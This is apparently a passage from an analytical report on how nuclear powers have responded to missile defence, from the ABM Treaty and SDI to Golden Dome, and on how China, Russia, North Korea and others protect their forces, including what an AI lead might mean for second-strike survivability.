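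American engineers responded by putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each warhead at a different target. The first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service in 1970, and submarine missiles that could carry ten or more followed a year later. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Moscow had 64 interceptors. If each had stopped one warhead, 22 Minuteman IIIs would have exhausted them, and the United States deployed 550.

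Britain had better reason to worry, because it could count on having only one submarine at sea. That submarine's 16 missiles carried 48 warheads, which was fewer than the number of interceptors around Moscow. Britain spent about £1 billion on a system of decoys called Chevaline, which was not ready until 1982. A rival that had lost most of its weapons to a first strike would be in Britain's position, even if it had started with an arsenal the size of Russia's.

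The United States was also planning a missile defence. In September 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a limited system to defend against China, which did not yet have a missile that could reach America. President Nixon redirected the programme in 1969 to protect missile silos, and the Senate let it continue by a single vote.

Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with missile defence. When President Johnson proposed limits in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Within a few years Moscow wanted limits too, probably because American technology was overtaking its own. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. The treaty banned nationwide defences and space-based interceptors, but allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each.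 A 1974 amendment cut this to one site.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the best example of a rival using negotiation to remove a threat to its second strike. But the United States gave up little that it wanted. Many American scientists doubted that the American system could stop a Soviet attack, and in October 1975, the day after its only site became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it. Each country could also check the other's compliance by satellite, because a national defence would have needed huge radars that took years to build.

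The treaty did not limit multiple warheads. The United States kept adding them after 1972, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own a few years later, although neither now faced more than a token defence. Missile defence therefore cannot fully explain the build-up. Military planners on both sides also wanted to hit more targets, including each other's silos. Multiple warheads had begun partly as a way to protect the ability to retaliate, but a single missile with ten accurate warheads could threaten that ability by putting several silos at risk, which made a first strike more tempting.

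### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), explored lasers, particle beams and orbiting interceptors. It cost about $30 billion in its first decade and never produced a working shield.

Most histories of SDI have relied on American sources, as Physics Today pointed out. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) instead uses official Soviet documents, which show serious concern about SDI but no single, consistent Soviet view of it. An earlier version of the study (Podvig, 2013) described Soviet policy as the result of a complicated process involving the military, the defence industry and the political leadership.

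The Soviet defence industry stood to gain from a big response. According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, Soviet weapons designers proposed nearly 300 research and development projects in 1985, at a cost of tens of billions of roubles, including some that would have imitated SDI. Soviet scientists advised against a race to build a similar shield, because decoys, faster missiles and anti-satellite weapons would cost far less. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that year, publicly promised an "asymmetric" response.

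Faster missiles would have helped the attacker because a missile is easiest to hit during the first three to five minutes, while its engines are burning and before it releases its warheads and decoys. The attacker can shorten that time by changing one missile design, but the defender must then enlarge its satellite constellation.

Podvig (2013) argues that uncertainty about the SDI shield encouraged the Soviet Union to invest in missiles, although SDI's supporters had hoped it would persuade Moscow that they were a poor investment. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union began several projects to build better intercontinental missiles that could beat a system like SDI.

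The Soviet Union kept trying to imitate the American programme for some time. In May 1987 it launched an 80-tonne mock-up of an orbiting laser station, which failed to reach orbit and fell into the Pacific. The launch was at most partly a response to Reagan, because Soviet work on laser weapons for space went back to the 1970s.

SDI also became an obstacle to disarmament. When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing to eliminate their ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory and Reagan refused. The next year Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI in exchange for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two men signed one.

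Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, and a claim that modest is hard to rule out. Podvig's documents are stronger evidence on the narrower question of arms control. He concludes that SDI was not decisive and made agreement harder. SDI was a research programme with no deployed weapons, but it gave Soviet designers a reason to start new missiles, some of which outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union.

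### The 2002 withdrawal and Russia's new weapons

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. Vladimir Putin reacted calmly, saying that Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences and so the decision did not threaten its security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, an arms treaty that had never entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia lost nothing by doing so and could keep its largest missiles, which carry up to ten warheads each.

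The missile defence that followed was small. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended mainly for North Korean missiles. The interceptors had hit their targets in little more than half of tests. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, about 78 would survive, still more than the 44 interceptors.

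If a disarming strike were 99 per cent effective, only about 16 Russian warheads would survive, and the United States could fire two or three interceptors at each. If each interceptor had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, two or three warheads would get through on average. So the American system would matter to Russia only after a near-complete disarming strike.

In March 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons and blamed their development on the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The strangest were Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, an underwater drone.

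Poseidon had already appeared on Russian television in November 2015, when cameras lingered on a supposedly secret slide. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate, according to Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). A submarine would release the drone in the Arctic, and it would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and explode off the American coast. The journey would take days, but a weapon meant for retaliation does not need to arrive quickly. Radio does not travel well underwater, so the drone would have to navigate and avoid defences without human help.

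Putin announced a successful test of the nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo on 29 October 2025. The submarine meant to carry it, the *Khabarovsk*, began sea trials in August 2026 and may join the navy within a year or two, according to *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 that draws on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030.

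Tests of the Burevestnik cruise missile have gone worse. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre counted 13 failures before the flight of 21 October 2025, and an accident in 2019 killed several Russian scientists. Russia said the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in the 2025 test, which would be an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. Norway confirmed the launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. In August 2026 two aircraft that track missile tests arrived on the archipelago, and a Norwegian analyst told The Insider that Russia might be preparing another launch (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026).

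A cruise missile flies too low for most ballistic missile defences to engage, and ground radar cannot detect it until it is about 40 kilometres away. But CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* notes that militaries have shot down many ordinary cruise missiles in recent wars. A missile that spends 15 hours in the air would also give defenders time to look for it.

### Whether missile defence was the real reason

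CSIS rejects the Russian explanation. It points to Putin's calm statement in 2001. It also argues that Washington left the treaty to deal with states such as North Korea, and that it kept trying to reassure Moscow. In New START, for example, the United States agreed not to convert its missile launchers to hold interceptors.

| Weapon | Origins | What it replaces | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
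| Sarmat, a large silo-based missile | Development began in 2011 | About 40 Soviet-built Voyevoda missiles | Successful test in May, the first in four years; Putin promised deployment by the end of the year |
| Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle | Soviet research in the 1980s | Warheads on a few existing missiles | In service in small numbers |
| Poseidon | Soviet idea from the 1950s | Nothing | In testing |
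| Burevestnik | First tests around 2016 | Nothing | In testing |

Russia would almost certainly have built something like Sarmat even without American missile defence, because its old missiles were wearing out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) describes a decades-long programme to replace every Soviet-era nuclear system. Missile defence may have influenced Sarmat's design, since Putin says it can fly more than 35,000 kilometres, far enough to approach the United States from the south and avoid radars that face north.

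Avangard fits Putin's account better, although Soviet engineers had begun work on such vehicles in response to SDI. Poseidon and Burevestnik fit it best, because they do not replace older weapons and would add little if Russia were sure that its ordinary missiles would get through.

But these weapons would also make sense as propaganda. An expert told The Insider, in *Russia adopting the Burevestnik after just one test is a publicity stunt*, that the missile was unreliable. CSIS thinks Putin used the 2025 flight to frighten Americans while Washington was considering long-range missiles for Ukraine. Design bureaus also benefit from such projects, and Soviet engineers had already tried to win support for a giant torpedo in the 1950s.

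Russia's slow pace suggests that it saw these weapons more as insurance than as an urgent need. A government that expected to lose its deterrent would not plan to rely on a missile that, more than 20 years after the treaty ended, had only one publicised success. Still, CSIS makes too much of the 2001 statement. Russia was poor then and hoped for good relations with Washington, so Putin had reason to sound unworried. By 2018 he had more money and a bitter quarrel with the West, while the American defence still had only 44 interceptors. Politics and budgets had changed far more than the military threat, and they probably determined how loudly Russia protested and how much it spent in response.

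### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against all kinds of missile attack, including those from Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, revives the idea of interceptors in orbit. The order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch, so it combines defence with counterforce.

Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ widely. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in March 2026 that it would cost $185 billion over ten years. In May the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carried out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, about three times as much per year. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Russia and China presumably find the real plan just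 as hard to judge, so they have reason to prepare for the alarming system described in the published order.

In September 2026, Guetlein described a more modest start. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to protect against small states and against a surprise attack on American leaders. Newer technology, including lasers or similar weapons, would follow by 2035.

The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer, the first of four steps in a competition with $3.2 billion in prizes. Flight tests should begin in 2027. On 1 December, Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition. Funding is uncertain. Congress provided $5.6 billion for these interceptors in 2025, but the Senate majority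 leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve the further $18 billion Trump wanted for Golden Dome.

Russia objected before flight tests began. In September 2025 Putin warned that interceptors in space could undo efforts to preserve the nuclear balance, and promised an appropriate response. Fox News reported that Dmitry Medvedev called the project highly provocative and said it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons that both countries had recognised in New START. On 21 October 2026 a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a United Nations committee that the United States would soon put weapons in space, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's report *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). Guetlein had announced the narrower first stage a month earlier, with no visible effect on the Russian position.

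China's foreign ministry said in May 2025 that it was seriously concerned and urged Washington to abandon the project. According to a US Air Force think tank report described in The Washington Times (2025), Chinese leaders particularly fear that the United States would attack their missiles before launch. That is an American reading of Chinese views, but Trump's order gives the fear some basis.

In late October 2026 China tested an orbiting weapon that could hit another satellite. The Pentagon later confirmed the test, according to *Кінетична зброя в космосі та «Золотий купол» за $1,2 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American news reports. Such a weapon could destroy interceptors in orbit or the satellites that guide American forces in a war over Taiwan. China had already shown in 2007, long before Golden Dome, that it could shoot down a satellite.

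So far, rivals have visibly reacted to Golden Dome mostly with speeches and with weapons they were already developing. In August 2026 the editor of a Russian defence magazine presented the Burevestnik missile as an answer to Golden Dome because it flies low, beneath the orbiting interceptors (Мулько, 2026, *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса*). But Russia had been testing the missile for about nine years when Trump announced Golden Dome.

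The larger reaction may come later. Brown (2025), in *What Will the U.S. Golden Dome Missile Defense Mean for Russia?*, expects Golden Dome to push Russia into an arms race when it can least afford one. New START expired in February 2026, so Russia can now legally take the cheap first step of putting more warheads on its existing missiles. Lamb and Grego consider this the simplest way to overwhelm a defence. They also expect glide vehicles, weapons that travel partly in orbit, and attacks on the defence's satellites.

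Lamb and Grego agree with CSIS that Golden Dome would not take away Russia's ability to retaliate. CSIS thinks a limited shield would help deter small attacks and keep the peace. This may be true of the 2028 version, but the United States has not promised to stop there, and Russia and China have to choose now which missiles they will have in the 2040s.

### How far AI would follow the same pattern

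The Soviet Union reacted to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) without waiting for it to work, and a rival would probably react to an AI lead before the leader could use it for a disarming strike. Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking launchers would only have to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. Early reactions to missile defence were often unhurried, though, because everyone could see that the threat was years away. A rival unsure whether an AI system already worked would have less reason to delay.

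Rivals facing AI superiority should also prefer cheap countermeasures, since decoys and jammers cost far less than copying the leader's systems. But Soviet scientists understood how an interceptor worked, so they could calculate what would defeat it. A rival could not do the same against secret tracking software.

New delivery systems are the least useful precedent for a short crisis. Even if the Russian experts are right, Poseidon may take as long as 14 years from its television appearance to its first patrol, far longer than the two to five years in Pimpale's forecast. Such weapons could still appeal to a rival that started early. They may also bring more automation. According to an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, only Russia has so far shown a willingness to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear weapon, Poseidon, but Golden Dome could lead other states to see automation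 as necessary for retaliation.

The biggest difference between missile defence and AI is how much a rival can see. The ABM Treaty worked because satellites could spot large radars and launch sites long before they were finished. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. According to the West Point analysis, nothing similar is likely to reveal the arrival of superintelligence. Some participants in the workshops that Geist and Lohn describe suggested limiting sensors instead, because AI would be hard to control and other states could monitor sensors. Such limits would not stop the leading state from making better use of the images it already has.

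Despite AI's recent progress, its military effects could also arrive slowly, as those of missile defence did. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, which would leave years to negotiate. This is plausible for technology that requires new ships, satellites or training, but less so for software that an intelligence agency could install on its own computers. A rival that cannot inspect those computers can still count interceptors in orbit, so it may judge the danger from the AI leader's software largely by the size of the leader's missile defences.

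## What nuclear states are doing now to protect their forces

Analysts outside government follow nuclear forces mostly by counting silos, submarines and radars in satellite images and by reading what officials publish. These sources are good evidence of what a state has built but much weaker evidence of why it built it. China needs the most attention because its arsenal is growing fastest and it is America's closest competitor in AI.

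### What China has built

Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. Most of the 2019 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Since 2020, China has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) breaks the force down by weapon.

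| Weapon | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| New solid-fuelled missiles in silos (DF-31B) | 320 | 150 |
| Older, larger missiles in silos (DF-5) | 23 | 71 |
| Road-mobile intercontinental missiles (DF-31A and DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| Road-mobile intermediate-range missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Missiles on six submarines (JL-3) | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for weapons still entering service | – | 19 |
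| Total | 867 | 620 |

China has more new silos than missiles to put in them. The Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that about 100 were loaded, as Liang reported in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026). An attacker that can't tell which silos are full has to hit them all. Targeting the 320 silos in China's three new fields with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, about two-fifths of the 1,550 that the New START treaty let the United States deploy.

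If China armed 150 of those missiles and an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one would survive is nearly four in five. With the 18 intercontinental missiles China had in 2006, it would have been about one in six.

This calculation assumes that the missiles have warheads on them, but in peacetime most do not. The Bulletin estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that China had about 34 warheads on missiles in January 2026. The estimate rests partly on private suggestions from American officials that submarines on patrol may carry nuclear-armed missiles. Each submarine has 12 missiles, so two at sea would account for 24 of the 34. Storing warheads apart from their missiles would delay retaliation by hours or possibly days, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

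The growth of China's arsenal has also slowed. The Pentagon put it in the low 600s at the end of 2024 but still expected it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030 (Noury, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, 2025). To get from 620 in mid-2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 85 warheads a year, up from an average of 47 a year since 2019. It may be preparing to do so, since it has expanded a warhead plant at Pingtong in Sichuan.

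On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first test of that missile at full range. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that the JL-2 could reach Hawaii and Alaska from waters near China, but not the continental United States. The Pentagon thinks China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with the JL-3, which flies more than 9,000 kilometres. A longer range lets submarines threaten more targets without leaving protected waters, an advantage the Soviet navy gained with its Delta-class submarines.

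### Whether China can launch on warning

Warning of an attack could let China fire its silo-based missiles before they were destroyed. Chinese military writers call this "early warning counterstrike". *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) lists what it requires, which is sensors that can detect and track an attack, forces that can launch at short notice, and a command system that can quickly turn a warning into an order. Logan and Saunders judge that China has all three in rudimentary form but does not appear to have adopted the posture yet.

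The sensors are the best documented part. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) lists large radars at five sites and three satellites that analysts believe watch for missile launches, although China describes the satellites as communications equipment. China also fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, and the Pentagon had reported a similar test in September 2023. The ability to fire quickly is more useful to a state that plans to launch before incoming warheads land than to one that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate later.

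The tests do not establish how China would behave in a war. The American analyst Decker Eveleth suggested that China might have been rehearsing a launch on warning when it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But China could also have fired a single missile over an ocean to check its range or to send a message to Washington.

China's official position is ambiguous. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper released by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, states that China is improving early warning, rapid response and the survivability of its forces. But it also repeats China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and commits to "striking only after being attacked".

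Whether launch on warning would break China's commitment to no first use depends on when an attack is considered to have begun. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 military textbook, said China could launch once it was certain that enemy missiles were on their way, and that this was compatible with no first use. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, has said the opposite. A 2020 text with the same title left the passage out but called for missiles to be on fairly high alert in peacetime. Cheng thinks the passage was left out to preserve the option of waiting until after a detonation, but the subject may equally have become too sensitive to print.

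Cheng cites Hans Kristensen's estimate that launch on warning would leave Chinese leaders only a couple of minutes to deliberate. The United States tries to limit the danger of false alarms by requiring two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. If each kind gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years.

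That protection weakens if software merges the data into one verdict before anyone compares the sensors. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites Chinese research on merging data this way, often with machine learning, and concludes that China probably has no firm rule requiring two sensors to agree. It also cites a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which missing a real attack was a greater concern than false alarms. But the literature might look much the same if China had strict safeguards, because engineers publish papers about detection while governments keep their launch rules secret.

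China seems much less interested in handing the decision to launch to someone else or to a machine. The white paper describes nuclear command as highly centralised under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Cheng thinks Xi, who has repeatedly purged the leaders of the missile force, would hesitate to give officers launch authority in advance. Richter and Tom also consider automated retaliation unlikely. In 2021 a writer in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, argued against it, citing false alarms in 1980 and 1983.

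China could probably launch some silo-based missiles on warning of an attack if they already carried warheads. To arm more of them in a crisis, it would have to move warheads out of storage, and American satellites might see the convoys. Washington could mistake the convoys for preparation to attack. Keeping warheads on the missiles all the time would avoid that problem but increase the risk of an accident or a mistaken launch.

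### The dispute over China's motives

Chinese planners have traditionally based the size of their arsenal on the retaliation they want to be able to carry out. Saunders (2021) told a congressional commission that they calculated how many warheads would survive a first strike, and later also accounted for the need to get past American missile defences.

If Chinese planners want 20 warheads to reach the United States, and expect 20 per cent of their arsenal to survive an attack and 80 per cent of those to get past the defences, they need 125 warheads. If they expect only 10 per cent to survive and half of those to get through, they need 400. If only 5 per cent would survive, with half still getting through, they need 800. The aim is the same in all three cases, so the size of the arsenal alone is not enough to show that China wants more than a secure second strike.

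Zhang argues that China's aim has stayed the same but its main adversary has changed. China designed its 1980s force to hit Soviet cities and stopped building once leaders thought it could. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which was then a kind of partner. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016 set the scale of the new force. Zhang says Beijing's chief worry was that American counterforce and missile defence could prevent China from retaliating.

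Zhang also writes that after border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, China rushed the warhead for one missile into production before testing the design, and its military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to stop an invasion. China might take similar shortcuts if it suddenly feared an American disarming strike.

In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) found from Chinese-language sources that Chinese strategists increasingly believed American non-nuclear weapons threatened China's nuclear forces. The strategists also feared that the United States might use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. China's response includes anti-satellite weapons, cyberattacks and jamming against American missile defences. Fravel and his colleagues found only limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy.

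Many American officials think China's buildup has a more ambitious aim. In 2021 the head of US Strategic Command called it a "strategic breakout". The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has linked it to a plan by Xi to give China a dominant position in the world. Others think China mainly wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

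Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on politics inside China. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) examines both political and technical drivers of the buildup. According to Cheng's summary, Xi's circle has become so closed and dependent on loyalty that there is less debate to slow the expansion, and its members feel both insecure and ambitious. If so, nobody may have done a calculation like the one above, or the result may not have mattered much.

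Zhang expects the size of China's buildup to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that the United States builds, so the most useful test of this explanation would be how China reacts to American choices. The explanation would look weaker if Washington cut back Golden Dome and China kept adding warheads at the same rate, or if China's arsenal grew well past 1,000 warheads towards the American and Russian totals.

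The weapons China chooses are also evidence. A planner worried about a first strike would spread warheads across many launchers, because a silo with several warheads is a more valuable target. The Bulletin lists one warhead for each missile in the new fields, which fits Zhang's account. The Pentagon believes China is also seeking low-yield warheads, which fit that account less well. They would do little to help China survive a disarming strike but could be useful for threats or limited attacks in a war over Taiwan.

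China's fear for the survival of its forces seems to best explain when its buildup began and most of what it has built. Other motives remain possible, because an arsenal that can survive an American attack also gives China more freedom to threaten its neighbours. The two aims, survival and coercion, should eventually lead to different diplomacy. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) reports the Tsinghua University scholar Wu Riqiang's argument that a China confident in its deterrent might accept measures to reduce nuclear risk. In December 2025, the Pentagon still saw no interest from Beijing in arms control talks.

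### What Chinese strategists write about AI and detection

The white paper lists military AI, missile defence, space and cyberspace among the developments changing the balance between attack and defence, but it does not connect any Chinese weapon to AI. Jiang (2026) explains that Beijing blames the danger on the unilateral behaviour of particular countries rather than on the technologies. On that view, American restraint would reassure China more than a general limit on AI.

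Chinese experts are more specific. A 2025 survey of their writings for the Jamestown Foundation found several fears about AI:

- Malware that finds and exploits flaws by itself could disrupt nuclear command, and officers would have little time to work out who was responsible.
- Swarms of drones could attack launchers, radars and command posts without using nuclear weapons.
- Underwater drones could follow missile submarines, a particular worry because China has few of them and they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers.

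The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies came closest to a forecast in March 2025. It expected American use of AI in nuclear command to increase what China needs for deterrence, and China to respond by making its forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences. Another group of analysts recommended adding backup networks and arranging critical systems so that they are harder for an intruder to map.

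Some Chinese experts doubt the threat, arguing that drones carry too little explosive to destroy a hardened silo, that they would struggle to hunt launchers in mountain caves, and that no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the open ocean. These are sound objections to drones as weapons, but they are less relevant to software that finds targets for nuclear missiles.

Most of the Chinese military's mainstream literature on AI is not about threats to its nuclear forces. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Most were about finding and striking targets faster or improving logistics, and few discussed the risk of escalation. The reviewers acknowledge that published journals may not reflect secret planning, but the journals suggest that the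 Chinese military sees AI mainly as something to use, and that a smaller group of specialists is concerned about the danger to its nuclear forces.

### Russia's doctrine, forces and alert practice

Russia inherited the kind of large, varied force that China is still building. It has mostly been replacing old weapons, and in November 2024 it also broadened the conditions under which it might use them. The doctrine that President Putin approved that month allows for nuclear use in five situations:

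- Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory or an ally's.
- An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or Russian forces abroad.
- An enemy attacks government or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russian nuclear retaliation.
- A conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus.
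- Russia has reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones are crossing its border in a mass attack.

The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the state's very existence. The last condition was new in 2024. An AI leader could meet the third condition without a nuclear weapon, for example by disabling a command centre with a cyberattack.

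Russia has not always acted on the broadest reading of its rules for using nuclear weapons. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones launched from lorries attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia and destroyed about ten aircraft, by American estimates. Ukraine said that AI had guided some of the drones when they lost contact with their operators. Russia moved bombers to more distant bases and retaliated with conventional weapons. It could limit its response in this way because its missiles and submarines were untouched, and an attack on those would test its restraint much more.

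When Russia moved its bombers, it was using the cheapest response available, better hiding. It is also renewing the forces it relies on most. It has replaced nearly all its Soviet-era road-mobile missiles with a newer type, the Yars, and by mid-2025 eight of its missile submarines were modern Borei-class boats. Modern submarines are harder to hear, but the programme does less to protect the missile launchers from better image analysis, because the new trucks are not much harder to see than the old ones.

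Russia keeps much of its missile force ready to fire. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that about 2,100 warheads worldwide were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. In February 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Putin announced a "special regime" of alert for Russia's nuclear forces. This seems to have meant extra staff at command posts, and American officials saw no significant movement of weapons. The announcement was as much a signal as a military precaution, and in a faster crisis other governments could easily mistake one for the other.

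Russian officers worried about AI before the current generation of models existed. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, describe General Staff concerns that better American capabilities would make Russia's second strike more vulnerable. These included space-based sensors that could track mobile missiles, and drone swarms that could destroy command posts. In December 2021 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, wanted talks with the United States to cover AI as well as offensive and defensive weapons. The talks stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

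Russia's armed forces have worked on AI for early warning and for air and missile defence. Russian military writers insist that people should remain part of nuclear decisions, and they recognise that AI systems can fail or create vulnerabilities that an enemy could exploit. McDonnell and colleagues caution that it is unclear how the principle of human involvement applies to Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for ordering retaliation. The public evidence shows that Russia is concerned about AI and interested in using it, but not that the General Staff has changed its nuclear plans because the United States is ahead.

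### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

North Korea has gone further than any other state in publicly threatening an automatic response. A September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

The Modern War Institute reads this as a possible sign of interest in full automation, but the law does not describe any machine. Kim could also carry out the threat through predelegation, by giving officers standing orders to fire if they lost contact with him. That would be much easier to arrange than a network of sensors and computers, but Kim would have to trust officers with the power to start a nuclear war. Austin Long, cited by Cheng, has argued that a party leadership that wants central control might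 avoid giving officers that power.

South Korea has openly planned to strike North Korean missiles before launch and to attack the leadership if war comes. Kim's forces are small, so killing him or cutting his communications might prevent any retaliation. North Korea uses its law on automatic nuclear retaliation to warn Seoul and Washington that attacking the leadership could set off the retaliation they meant to prevent. The threat is useful even if North Korea has no arrangement for automatic launch.

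The law could also make a conventional war harder to control. It applies even if an attack on the command system is non-nuclear or fails, so an American strike on a communications centre might be enough to trigger it. So might a cyber operation that North Korean officers noticed and misunderstood. AI would make both kinds of attack more likely if it helped the United States find the important connections in the network.

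North Korea is also hiding its missiles better. It has tested solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, which crews can prepare much faster than liquid-fuelled ones. It has also launched shorter-range missiles from a train and from beneath a reservoir. These measures need little advanced technology, and some would force an attacker to watch many more places.

### India, Pakistan, Britain and France

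India and Pakistan are preparing mainly for each other, though India is also preparing for China. India, which has a policy of no first use, tested a long-range missile with several warheads in March 2024 and commissioned its second ballistic missile submarine that August. Pakistan tested its own multiple-warhead missile, Ababeel, in 2017. Its military said the aim was to keep its missiles effective as missile defences spread in the region, which referred to Indian missile defence.

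Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea continuously since 1969. If the submarine's commander concludes that Britain's government no longer exists, the commander opens a letter of last resort from the prime minister. The checks beforehand reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4. The letter reportedly tells the commander to retaliate, hold fire, put the submarine under an ally's command, or decide alone. Each new prime minister writes four letters by hand, one for each submarine, and the navy destroys them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

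This is a form of predelegation, but without the time pressure of launch on warning, because a hidden submarine can wait for days while its commander checks what has happened. The letter would be useless if the AI leader had already found the submarine.

In 2021 Britain raised the limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing how many were operational. It cited a range of technological and doctrinal threats without naming AI. In March 2026 France decided to enlarge its arsenal, then about 290 warheads, amid war in Ukraine and European doubts about American protection. More warheads would not make either country's submarines harder to find.

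### Whether any state has acted because of AI

No nuclear state is publicly known to have built nuclear weapons, moved them or put them on alert specifically because another state was ahead in AI. The motives in this table are inferences, except where governments have stated them.

| State | What it has done | Most likely motives | Public connection to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | More warheads, silos, mobile missiles and warning sensors | American counterforce and missile defence, Taiwan, status | White paper names AI as a challenge to strategic stability |
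| Russia | New missiles and submarines, looser conditions for nuclear use | Ageing weapons, the war in Ukraine, American missile defence | General Staff wanted AI included in talks in 2021 |
| North Korea | Law on automatic retaliation, faster and better hidden missiles | Fear of an attack on its leaders and missiles | None in the 2022 law |
| India and Pakistan | Multiple warheads, submarines for India | Each other; China for India; missile defence for Pakistan | None evident |
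| Britain and France | Higher limit for Britain, decision to enlarge for France | Russia; doubts about American protection for France | Britain cited unspecified technological threats |

Timing is the strongest evidence against AI as the original cause of China's buildup. According to Zhang, China settled the buildup's scale in 2015 and 2016, years before large language models. AI may still affect how China completes it, including how many silos it fills and how many warheads it keeps on alert. Chinese work on using AI to filter warning data is already under way, but its purpose is to speed up a response China was planning anyway.

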